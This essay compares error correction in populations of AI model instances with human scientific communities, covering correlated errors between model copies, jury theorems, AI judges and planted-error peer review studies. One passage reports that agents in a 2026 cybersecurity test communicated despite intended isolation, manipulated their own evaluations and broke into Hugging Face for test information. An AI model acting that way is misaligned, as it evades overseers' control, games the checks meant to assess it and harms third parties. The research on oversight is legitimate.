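# How populations of AI model instances differ from human scientific communities in correcting errors

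## How does human science correct its mistakes, and why compare AI populations with it?

Self-correction is the tendency of a research community to find and abandon its own false results. Individual scientists are often wrong, and some are careless or dishonest, but other scientists eventually find many of their mistakes. Philosophers and sociologists of science mostly attribute this to scientists checking, criticising and competing with one another. AI companies now give research tasks to large groups of AI systems, including research into whether AI systems are safe, and some people hope that these groups will correct themselves as scientists do. But the members of such a group may all be copies of one model. They also work very fast and have no careers or natural lifespan.

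### Models, instances and populations

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its weights, billions of learned numbers, determine how it behaves. The developer first trains the model to predict text from a huge collection of writing, then shapes its behavior with examples and rewards in a stage called post-training. After that, the weights of a released model don't change. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that every server running a given Claude model loads the same unchanging file.

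An instance is one running copy of a model. Instances of the same model differ only in their context, which is the text each one works from (instructions, notes, messages and its own earlier work). *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's document describing how its models should behave, notes that instances share no memory. Many run briefly on one subtask, without information about how it fits into the larger task. A population is many instances working on related problems, usually with shared records or messages. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share architecture, data or training methods.

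Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on testing whether they do. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to tools. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction.

In a hypothetical case, a developer needs to know whether its newest model behaves as well in real use as it does in tests, so it starts four hundred instances of an earlier model to find out. Some read the literature and write down hypotheses. Others build simulated offices with fake email and colleagues, and run the new model inside them. A third group reads the transcripts and counts violations, and fifty instances only challenge the findings of the rest. By the next morning, the shared record holds ninety short reports, most of them in agreement, and a handful of human researchers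 must decide how much to trust that agreement.

Populations of this size and larger already do research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and had proved that the equations can break down under a smooth outside force. A computer then checked the proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) recount that episode in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* and describe their own runs at Purdue University. They gave groups of agents a topic, papers and computing tools, but no scientific ideas, and had a fresh agent review every result. Within weeks the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take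 them months.

### Seven mechanisms and what each one needs

Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for the idea that science advances by refutation, attributed scientific objectivity to "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" rather than to scientists trying hard to be objective. *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) reproduces the passage, which comes from *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. In Popper's account, scientists criticise work freely, whatever its author's standing, and settle disputes by public experience, which anyone who takes the trouble can repeat.

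The sociologist Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, came to a compatible view. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists have more integrity than other people, and thought it more plausible that they behave well because fellow experts can check their results. He described four norms behind this arrangement:

- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it.
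- "Communism" (Merton's own quotation marks): findings belong to the community, so scientists must publish them and keep only the recognition.
- Disinterestedness: whatever a scientist's private motives, the institution makes honest reporting the prudent course.
- Organised scepticism: scientists hold back judgement and examine every belief by evidence and logic, including beliefs that other institutions treat as sacred.

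Norms of this sort work through particular mechanisms, and each mechanism needs something in order to function.

The first way human science corrects its mistakes is by testing theories against the world. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to test Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would bend their light and shift their apparent positions. In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from pseudoscience, Popper (1957) used this case to argue that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky, meaning that a different observation would have refuted the theory. Researchers also have to say beforehand what would count as failure, since anyone can rescue a theory afterwards with an extra assumption. Such tests depend on an outcome the researchers do not control and a standard they set before seeing it.

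Replication by a second team catches problems that a single test misses, such as a faulty instrument, a lucky sample or invented data. The second team must be independent of the first. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, an essay from the French computing institute Inria, says that those who check must differ from those who produce in equipment, training and incentives, so that their errors are largely unrelated. Replication also requires someone willing to spend time on it.

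Organised criticism can also uncover assumptions that a faithful replication would repeat. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, the philosopher Longino argues that scientists rely on assumptions to connect data to hypotheses. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only for someone who assumes that hormones regulate the processes in which they occur. Scientists seldom state such assumptions because they take them for granted, so exposing them requires a critic with a different outlook.

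Longino sets four conditions for criticism to have this effect. The community must provide venues for criticism, members must respond to it and sometimes change their views, and there must be public standards that critics can appeal to. The fourth condition is "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) explains this as a presumption that any perspective can contribute, although people can lose equal standing if they ignore criticism.

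Members of a community that satisfies all four can still all make the same mistake. Assumptions that every member shares are, in Longino's phrase, "shielded from criticism", and may even gain strength from having survived it. Such an error, which every member of a group makes and none can point out to the others, is a shared blind spot. The four hundred instances would have one if they all took the new model's good conduct in an imitation office as evidence that it would behave well in a real one, but the model could tell the two apart. Longino's remedy is criticism from other communities, though she admits that those with something useful to say may be too distant in space or time to help.

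Scientists also divide their labour among rival approaches, which helps them find solutions they would miss if everyone took the same approach. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that a sensible researcher might choose a less promising approach because having few competitors can still give them a good chance of reward. This safeguard works only if researchers pursue different approaches and have some reason to.

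Competition for credit gives scientists much of their motive to use the other correction mechanisms. Merton observed that recognition is the only property scientists keep in their discoveries. Rivals therefore gain by exposing a flaw, and authors risk their reputations if one is found. This incentive works only on researchers who have a lasting identity and expect others to catch their mistakes.

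Generational turnover removes errors that their defenders will not give up. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up familiar with it. This often takes decades, and it requires newcomers who learn a field's skills without adopting all of its commitments. The skills matter as much as the newcomers' independence. They include a feel for when results are trustworthy, which supervisors pass on and which Jeannot doubts anyone can fully write down.

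Independent institutions protect science's other ways of correcting mistakes, provided their funding and authority are separate. Scientists in different universities, companies and countries answer to different funders, so a critic whom one employer silences may publish from another. Thousands of researchers also pursue questions that no committee has endorsed, and Jeannot credits this with penicillin and with the discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers.

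### A mixed record

Human scientists often fall short of these conditions. When experimenters planted errors in manuscripts sent for peer review, reviewers missed most of them. Other teams that repeated published psychology studies failed to reproduce a large share of the findings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists rarely attempt replications, and contradicted results persist in the literature. The same entry lists documented biases among reviewers, such as favouring prestigious authors, and notes that two reviewers of the same paper often disagree. By its account, debunking Andrew Wakefield's false 1998 claim that a common vaccine causes autism took twelve years. In 1942 Merton wrote of a "virtual absence of fraud" in science, a claim few sociologists would make so strongly now.

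The fair comparison for a population of AI instances is therefore a community that corrects itself slowly and unevenly and leaves some errors standing for decades. This lowers the standard that AI populations have to meet, perhaps too far for safety research, where a developer can act on a false result long before anyone retracts it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have given reasons to doubt that automated alignment work would catch its own errors.

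### The hope

If people of average virtue can produce reliable knowledge under good arrangements, perhaps AI models with average faults can too. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, Askell and Carlsmith concede that training is far from perfect and that any given model could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, which humans must be able to find and correct. They also foresee many instances working autonomously and perhaps compressing decades of scientific progress into a few years. A model would then not have to be right about everything at the outset, only about enough, as long as it does not resist correction. Its instances could find the faults in one another's experiments, and eventually in the methods that produced the model, so that the next model starts with fewer faults.

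The clause about resisting correction matters because the habits that spread useful findings through a community will spread a bad plan just as well. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with an example from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to keep them isolated. They cooperated very well, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, sharing discoveries and dividing up tasks. They also organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests.

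Törnberg concludes that scientific institutions turn the work of fallible individuals into reliable knowledge, but that they developed around human abilities and limits, so nobody can assume they will work for agents. He proposes testing this by comparing matched populations of agents under different rules, an experiment no one can run with human scientists.

### Where the two kinds of community differ

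The most obvious difference between AI populations and human scientific communities is that a model can be copied. A scientist can ask a colleague with a different history to check a result, but a second instance of a model has the same weights and only a new context. Because the new instance has not read the reasoning behind the result, it can catch mistakes that came from the first instance's notes and earlier steps, but it shares any mistakes that come from the weights.

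The problem extends beyond exact copies, because two models with different weights may have learned from the same text or gone through the same post-training. Jeannot describes a pipeline in which agents with the same blind spots propose, design, analyse and validate, and he calls replication inside it an echo. Yet the same essay lists as strengths of AI systems that they draw on every discipline at once and lack the confirmation biases that lead whole communities to overlook a promising direction. These two claims are in tension, and only measurements of how often models err together can settle how far each is true.

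Speed can also both help and hinder correction. Agents could replicate and re-evaluate findings continuously, as Törnberg suggests, which human scientists hardly ever have time to do. But they can also build a great deal of new work on a mistake before anyone notices it, while the people overseeing them fall behind. Merton thought that quackery was rarer in science than in medicine or law because scientists answer to fellow experts, while doctors and lawyers serve clients who cannot judge the work. A human team with months of unread reports is more like those clients than like fellow experts.

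AI instances have no careers, which removes a familiar obstacle to correcting errors. No instance has spent thirty years on a theory or would lose a grant by withdrawing a claim. But without careers, instances also don't face the threat of disgrace. Operators can copy agents, replace them or run them under changing identities, which Törnberg notes makes obligations and sanctions harder to enforce.

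Model instances end all the time, many after a single subtask, but this doesn't change the population's errors because the next instance loads the same model file. Real turnover happens when the developer trains a new model. Even then, an old error can survive because a flawed result may enter the new model's training text, and Jeannot warns that it then shapes later hypotheses and experiments.

In the imagined project, a single developer chose the training data, the rewards, the question, the tools and the fifty critics, and it decides which of the ninety reports outsiders will read. Merton listed centralised control among the things that narrowed the scope of science in the totalitarian states of his day. But a company is not a state, and rival developers, universities and government testing bodies can supply the outside criticism that Longino asks for. How much they can examine depends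 largely on the access the developer gives them.

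## How much is agreement between copies worth?

Most of the ninety reports in the imagined project agree, and their readers would like to count that agreement as evidence. If ninety scientists had worked separately and reached the same conclusion, it would be hard to dismiss. Whether agreement among ninety instances of one model deserves similar trust depends on how often the instances make the same mistake.

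### Condorcet's theorem and its weak point

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analysed juries that vote on a yes-or-no question. Suppose all jurors have the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and their votes are independent, so that one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 76% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time in a jury of three, 96% in a jury of nine, and almost always in a jury of 101.

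Both of Condorcet's conclusions are controversial. According to *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later theorists have derived rival results in which a small group does best, or in which even enormous groups remain fallible. Much of the trouble comes from the assumption that votes are independent. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this assumption holds only if the fact being judged, such as the defendant's guilt, is the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence that every juror saw. If a witness lies convincingly, adding jurors only makes the majority more likely to reach the verdict that the lie supports.

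Copies of a model have another common cause, their weights, even if they read different papers and run different experiments.

### A shared blind spot in numbers

Suppose every copy of a model gives the wrong answer on the same 5% of questions. On the other 95%, each copy is right 80% of the time, and the copies err independently. A single copy scores 76% (0.95 × 0.80). A majority vote of three copies scores 85% and a majority vote of nine scores 93%, which is almost as good as Condorcet's independent jurors. But the score then levels off, and even ten thousand copies can't score above 95%, because they all get the remaining questions wrong.

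The more errors voting removes, the larger the share of the remaining errors that no copy can point out. The blind spot causes about a fifth of a single copy's errors but nearly three quarters of a nine-copy majority's.

Statisticians summarise this with the effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a given correlated panel. The usual formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

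n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here n_eff is the effective number of judges, k is the actual number, and ρ (rho) is the average error correlation between pairs of judges. Error correlation measures how much two judges tend to be wrong on the same questions, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always err together. n_eff equals k when ρ is 0 and falls to one when ρ is 1. For values in between, n_eff approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows but never exceeds it.

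In the example, two copies are both wrong on 8.8% of questions, which includes the 5% in the blind spot and another 3.8% where both are wrong by chance. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on 5.8% of questions (0.24 × 0.24), and if their errors always coincided, on 24%. The actual 8.8% is one sixth of the way from 5.8% to 24%, so ρ is 1/6. Four hundred copies are therefore worth 5.9 independent judges, and adding more copies can't raise that number above six.

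The effective number measures how much a panel's vote varies, not how often its majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining fallible solvers, proves that as a panel grows, its majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right. In the example, that share is 5%. Suppose instead that each copy is right 59% of the time on half of the questions and 93% of the time on the other half. Average accuracy is still 76% and the correlation is almost unchanged, at 0.16, but the majority's error rate now approaches zero as the panel grows, because each copy is more likely to be right than wrong even on the harder half. Shared difficulty therefore increases the number of copies needed for a reliable majority, but adding copies doesn't correct errors on questions that most copies get wrong.

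Voting works better when there are more than two possible answers, because the right answer can win with a minority of the votes if the wrong votes are split. In one case from *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but the right answer was its most common one on 45%. On the other 55%, adding votes made a wrong answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions and found that on most of the questions, a vote among 64 answers from one model did worse than a single answer.

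### Random variation and shared bias

Averaging the answers of many copies reduces random variation but not the bias they share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) separated the two using Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. Numerical estimates make a good test because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

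Fifteen models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters answered 529 questions, each about 350 times. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and the individual answer's departure from that average. If a team averages the estimates of N copies, its expected squared error is

μ² + A + B/N

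where μ is the model's overall bias, A is the variance of its average error from question to question, and B is the variance between copies answering the same question. Only B/N shrinks as the team grows.

For the typical model, 90.6% of the variance in error was common to all copies, so the correlation between two copies' errors was 0.906. At that correlation, thirty copies are equivalent to 1.1 independent estimators. Averaging thirty copies' answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had scattered evenly around the truth.

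Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors of two teammates were practically unrelated. Each copy made a fresh guess, but the guesses clustered around the wrong number. All fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, although this tendency explained only about a sixth of the error the copies shared. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed team error by about 1% at most.

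These were small models with extended reasoning switched off, so their biases may be larger than those of current leading systems. But reasoning does not necessarily make copies more independent. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared almost 75,000 answers on five benchmarks, drawn from the same weights with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. The damage was limited because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the outcome. A population of reasoning instances would make fewer mistakes but agree more closely on those it made.

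### Nine judges worth two

A developer could try to avoid the problem by using different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its answer differed from the most common human label.

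Over 1,000 pairs, the mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For nine judges, the formula gives 2.18 effective judges, of which the first five already supplied 1.96. Adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best single member on 71.8%. To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli recorded how often each judge confused one label with another on easy, medium and hard pairs, then simulated judges who made those mistakes independently. The simulated panel was right on about 94% of pairs. Shared difficulty, measured by how much the human labellers disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the pairs more finely.

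All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, about the same share as the blind spot in the worked example. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%.

Kohli found between 2.0 and 2.5 effective judges on three further tasks, and the best single judge beat the panel on all three. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Giving more weight to better judges helped little. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap on one task and less on the others.

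Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" label. Defensible readings can't explain all of the shared errors, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent judges.

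### Are people more independent?

Kohli also estimated the effective number for human annotators on the three datasets with a hundred human labels per item, and got 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03. These are roughly twice the figure for the models, and Kohli suggests that the deficit is specific to models. The calculation is too weak to establish this, because for each item Kohli drew ten labels from the pooled human answers and treated them as a panel of ten, rather than following the same people from one item to the next.

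A more serious problem is that the answer key is the majority view of the same people. If most of them misread a sentence, their misreading becomes the correct answer, and a model that reads the sentence properly is marked wrong. The measure therefore can't detect errors that most of these people share.

Noise also raises the formula's effective number. An annotator who clicks at random on every tenth item adds no knowledge but is less correlated with the others. For this reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič do not accept low correlation alone as evidence of diversity. Kohli's figures suggest that members of a crowd differ more from one another than leading models do, but they offer little evidence about scientists who studied the same textbooks.

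Older evidence shows that people with similar training do fail on the same problems. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and did not communicate. Engineers had hoped that such programs would fail independently, which would make a vote among them extremely reliable. In a million random tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, mostly because of a few kinds of mistake.

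Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained how this could happen without any contact between programmers. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so the chance that two programs both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive whenever both tend to fail on the same inputs. Ghanem (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Engineering standards call a checker independent if it has separate staff, management and funding, but two organisations can meet all those conditions and still share errors because they license the same model.

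Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the initial screening. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The main cause was a geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle passing through all three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

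Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio of programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. More than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, which any two sounder programs could outvote. The worst trio failed 419 times. But the 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

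### Copies compared with different models

Models from different developers usually make less correlated errors than copies of one model do, but the difference is smaller than their separate origins might suggest. In the Fermi study, the error correlation was 0.906 for two copies and 0.591 for two different models. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% relative to teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

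*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, used 21 judges to check whether product descriptions supported claims about the products, such as their colour. The judges were seven models, each given three differently worded prompts. The error correlation was 0.53 for the same model under two prompts and 0.34 for two different models, and the 21 judges together were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Changing the prompt makes copies' errors somewhat less alike, but changing the model has a larger effect. When only three votes were used, three models with one prompt each scored 91.8%, and one model with three prompts scored 89.9%.

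This panel outperformed its best member, by 95% to 92%, so a panel with a low effective number can still be useful. An expert rechecked 100 of its unanimous verdicts and upheld all of them. The error rate in Kohli's study was 9.1%, and the task probably explains most of the difference, since the answer is usually in the description. The sample was also favourable, because it included only cases in which the panel agreed with the label that the product's generator had intended. And 100 correct verdicts out of 100 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

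Lower correlation is useful only if it reduces the number of mistakes that slip past both judges. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. They show that this rate depends on just three quantities:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. Both then accept 9.8% of them. Lowering ρ to 0.26 brings this down to 8.2%, while leaving ρ alone and lowering each model's error rate to 15% brings it down to 6.8%.

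Gorbett and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to get verdicts from 15 models. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared error in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer choosing a second model as a checker would learn more by testing the pair than by looking at who made the models.

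| Study | Judges compared | Error correlation | Most the panel could be worth (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Copies of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | One model, different prompts | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Different families | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Kohli | Different models, same family | 0.44 | 2.3 |
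| Kohli | Different families | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Different models, same family | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Different families | 0.26 | 3.8 |

Rows from different studies are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ, but within each study, more closely related judges are more correlated. Taken at face value, the table implies that the ninety reports are worth between one and two independent reports if copies wrote them all, and at most about four if they came from many model families.

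*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that a vote among independently trained models can select correct answers better than a model trained to grade each step of a solution. According to the paper's analysis, the benefit depends on how weakly the models' errors are correlated, so it supports using a panel of different models only when they tend to make different errors.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

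Two large studies from 2025 found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, so the problem may not fade by itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% on the second, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even after the study accounted for shared company and architecture.

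Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached the same result with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure removes the agreement that two accurate models would show by chance, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. They don't know what does, though the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

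Faulty answer keys could account for some of this overlap. When a key is wrong, every model that finds the right answer appears to make the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of recorded errors as models improve. The models in both studies are also old, but more recent results still show heavy overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

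### What short questions leave out

All of these tasks have an answer key, and a model can finish most of them in moments. Research differs from these tasks in ways that could raise or lower the correlation.

The measured values depend on the questions as well as the models. If the worked example also included an equal number of questions that every copy answers correctly, ρ would rise from 0.17 to 0.28 without any change in the copies. A figure measured on sentence pairs or product listings therefore can't be assumed to hold for a research programme.

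Copies doing research can also run experiments, and the results can contradict what their shared weights lead them all to expect. A panel of copies answering from memory lacks this independent check. The check works only to the extent that the copies choose tests that could expose their error and interpret the results correctly, and both depend on the same weights.

Open research often has no answer key for calculating ρ. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", and count how often both models accept both claims. Each such case proves a shared error without anyone knowing the right answer. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% was false. The errors it missed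 included consistent mistakes, where both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Without an answer key, these look the same as agreement on the truth.

Finally, in science one valid counterexample outweighs any majority, so a population may need only one member to find the right answer, provided the others can recognise it. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, 14 points above the majority's score. A population could gain those points only if its members could tell a correct minority answer from a mistaken one.

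## Can copies find the errors in each other's work?

A critic names a particular fault that others can then check, whereas a vote only counts answers. In the imagined project, fifty instances act as critics, and each looks for mistakes in a report by another copy of the same model.

### What a fresh context removes

A new instance that receives only the finished work has no earlier reasoning to defend, but it shares the first instance's knowledge and habits. It will probably accept a false claim the first instance found plausible, and it tends to overlook what that instance left out.

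Two experiments measured how much it helps to have a new instance check the work, and their results disagree. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to build three small programs, such as a room-booking service, from written specifications, and to write tests for them. They then ran the tests on 46 versions of such programs, each with one deliberate fault. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults, averaged over five runs, and tests by a new instance of the same model caught 95.4%.

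The builder had made no mistakes in the programs, but it had not tested some details that it got right, so its tests would miss a later change that broke those details. For example, its tests never caught two faults that tied a record to a user's login session instead of to the user, while the new instance caught these in 6 of 10 attempts. The builder and the new instance did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults. In one program, both caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, and a model from another company never caught the fifteenth either.

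Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found almost no benefit from reviewing work in a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that it had written, each with five planted errors. The scoring rewarded finding planted errors and penalised other comments. The model scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new session, a difference that could easily be chance. A second round of review in the original conversation scored only 21.7%, significantly worse than the new session.

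The new instances had different tasks in the two experiments, which may explain why the results disagree. In Song's experiment, the new instance looked for faults in a finished piece of work. In Sion and April's, it wrote tests from the specification alone before seeing any code, and those tests alone caught 90.6% of the faults. It then read the code and added more tests, so some of its advantage may come from extra work. A critic in the imagined project could do something similar by listing what a sound experiment would need before opening the report.

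Criticism also produces false alarms. In Sion and April's experiment, only 0.7% of the new instance's tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release. After correcting a defect in their test software, Sion and April calculated that the tests would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. The builder could reject objections that contradicted the specification, and it never broke a working program because of a mistaken objection.

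### Do models favour their own work?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text higher than equally good text from another source. Critics with this bias would be lenient when judging the work of other copies of the same model. Many studies have reported self-preference, but it is hard to measure, since a model may prefer its own answer because it is better.

Researchers therefore began to count only cases in which the model's own answer was wrong. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model usually gets a question wrong because it finds the question hard, so it's also likely to misjudge other models' answers to it. They had each judge compare its own wrong answer with a better one, and another model's wrong answer with the same better one. They count a result as self-preference only if the judge favors its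 own wrong answer more strongly than the other model's.

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control, and it varied across models and tasks. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65% of its vote on average, 23 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than it favoured other models' inferior summaries. All of these models are now old. The larger ones tended to show more self-preference.

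*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise reports that models prefer text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave similarly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge that a text is its own or another's biases its verdict in both directions.

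Shared ignorance is harder to fix than labels in a shared record, which an operator can remove, and Roytburg and colleagues' control suggests that it is also the larger problem. Their judges often accepted wrong answers to questions they had also got wrong, regardless of who wrote the answers. A critic with the same weights as the author will often be checking answers to questions it would also get wrong.

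### Errors planted in scientific papers

Researchers can measure how much a reviewer misses by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewer reports. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, including two commercial review tools. The first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak made harder ones, often by deleting necessary information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93.

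Most of that gain seems to come from differences between the systems. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. This suggests that copies of a model may not find errors the others miss, although Litvak did not try settings that would have made the runs more varied.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data) and about whether the authors had reported every measure they took. Without these, readers can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published only the one that worked, but no system pointed out that the statements were missing. The flaw in the imagined project is also an omission, since nobody tested whether the new model could tell the simulated office from a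 real one. A critic can't find that flaw by checking the sentences in a report, and has to think of the missing experiment instead.

Litvak did not measure false positives, which are complaints about faults that don't exist. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors and made 512 comments on the ten papers. Nobody knows how many of its other comments were valid, because the original papers had flaws of their own. Litvak also used an AI judge to match comments to planted errors and checked only some of the matches by hand.

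Two larger benchmarks give similar detection rates. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields. Their best system caught 71.6%, and six different models run in the same review program together caught 83.3%. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, and the best of twelve systems caught 70.6% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning.

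Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the reviewers unaltered copies of the papers and had a panel of AI judges and mathematical software assess the complaints. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Among those from the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Their most useful result for a population of copies is that detailed instructions more than doubled the detection rate. They ran the same agent, with the same model and tools, under a one-sentence request for a referee report and under long, detailed instructions. Detection rose from 28.8% to 61.0% in astrophysics and from 34.4% to 73.3% in machine learning. The agent just read the paper and replied when given the short request, but it wrote and ran programs to check the numbers when given the long instructions. A model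 can therefore find much of what it misses by default.

Instructions did not correct every habit. The agent could download the papers a manuscript cited but never did, even under the detailed instructions. Operators can correct a habit that all copies share once they notice it. A system that forced its models to read the cited papers caught 46.7% of citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Forced reading gave no advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already.

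### How well do people do?

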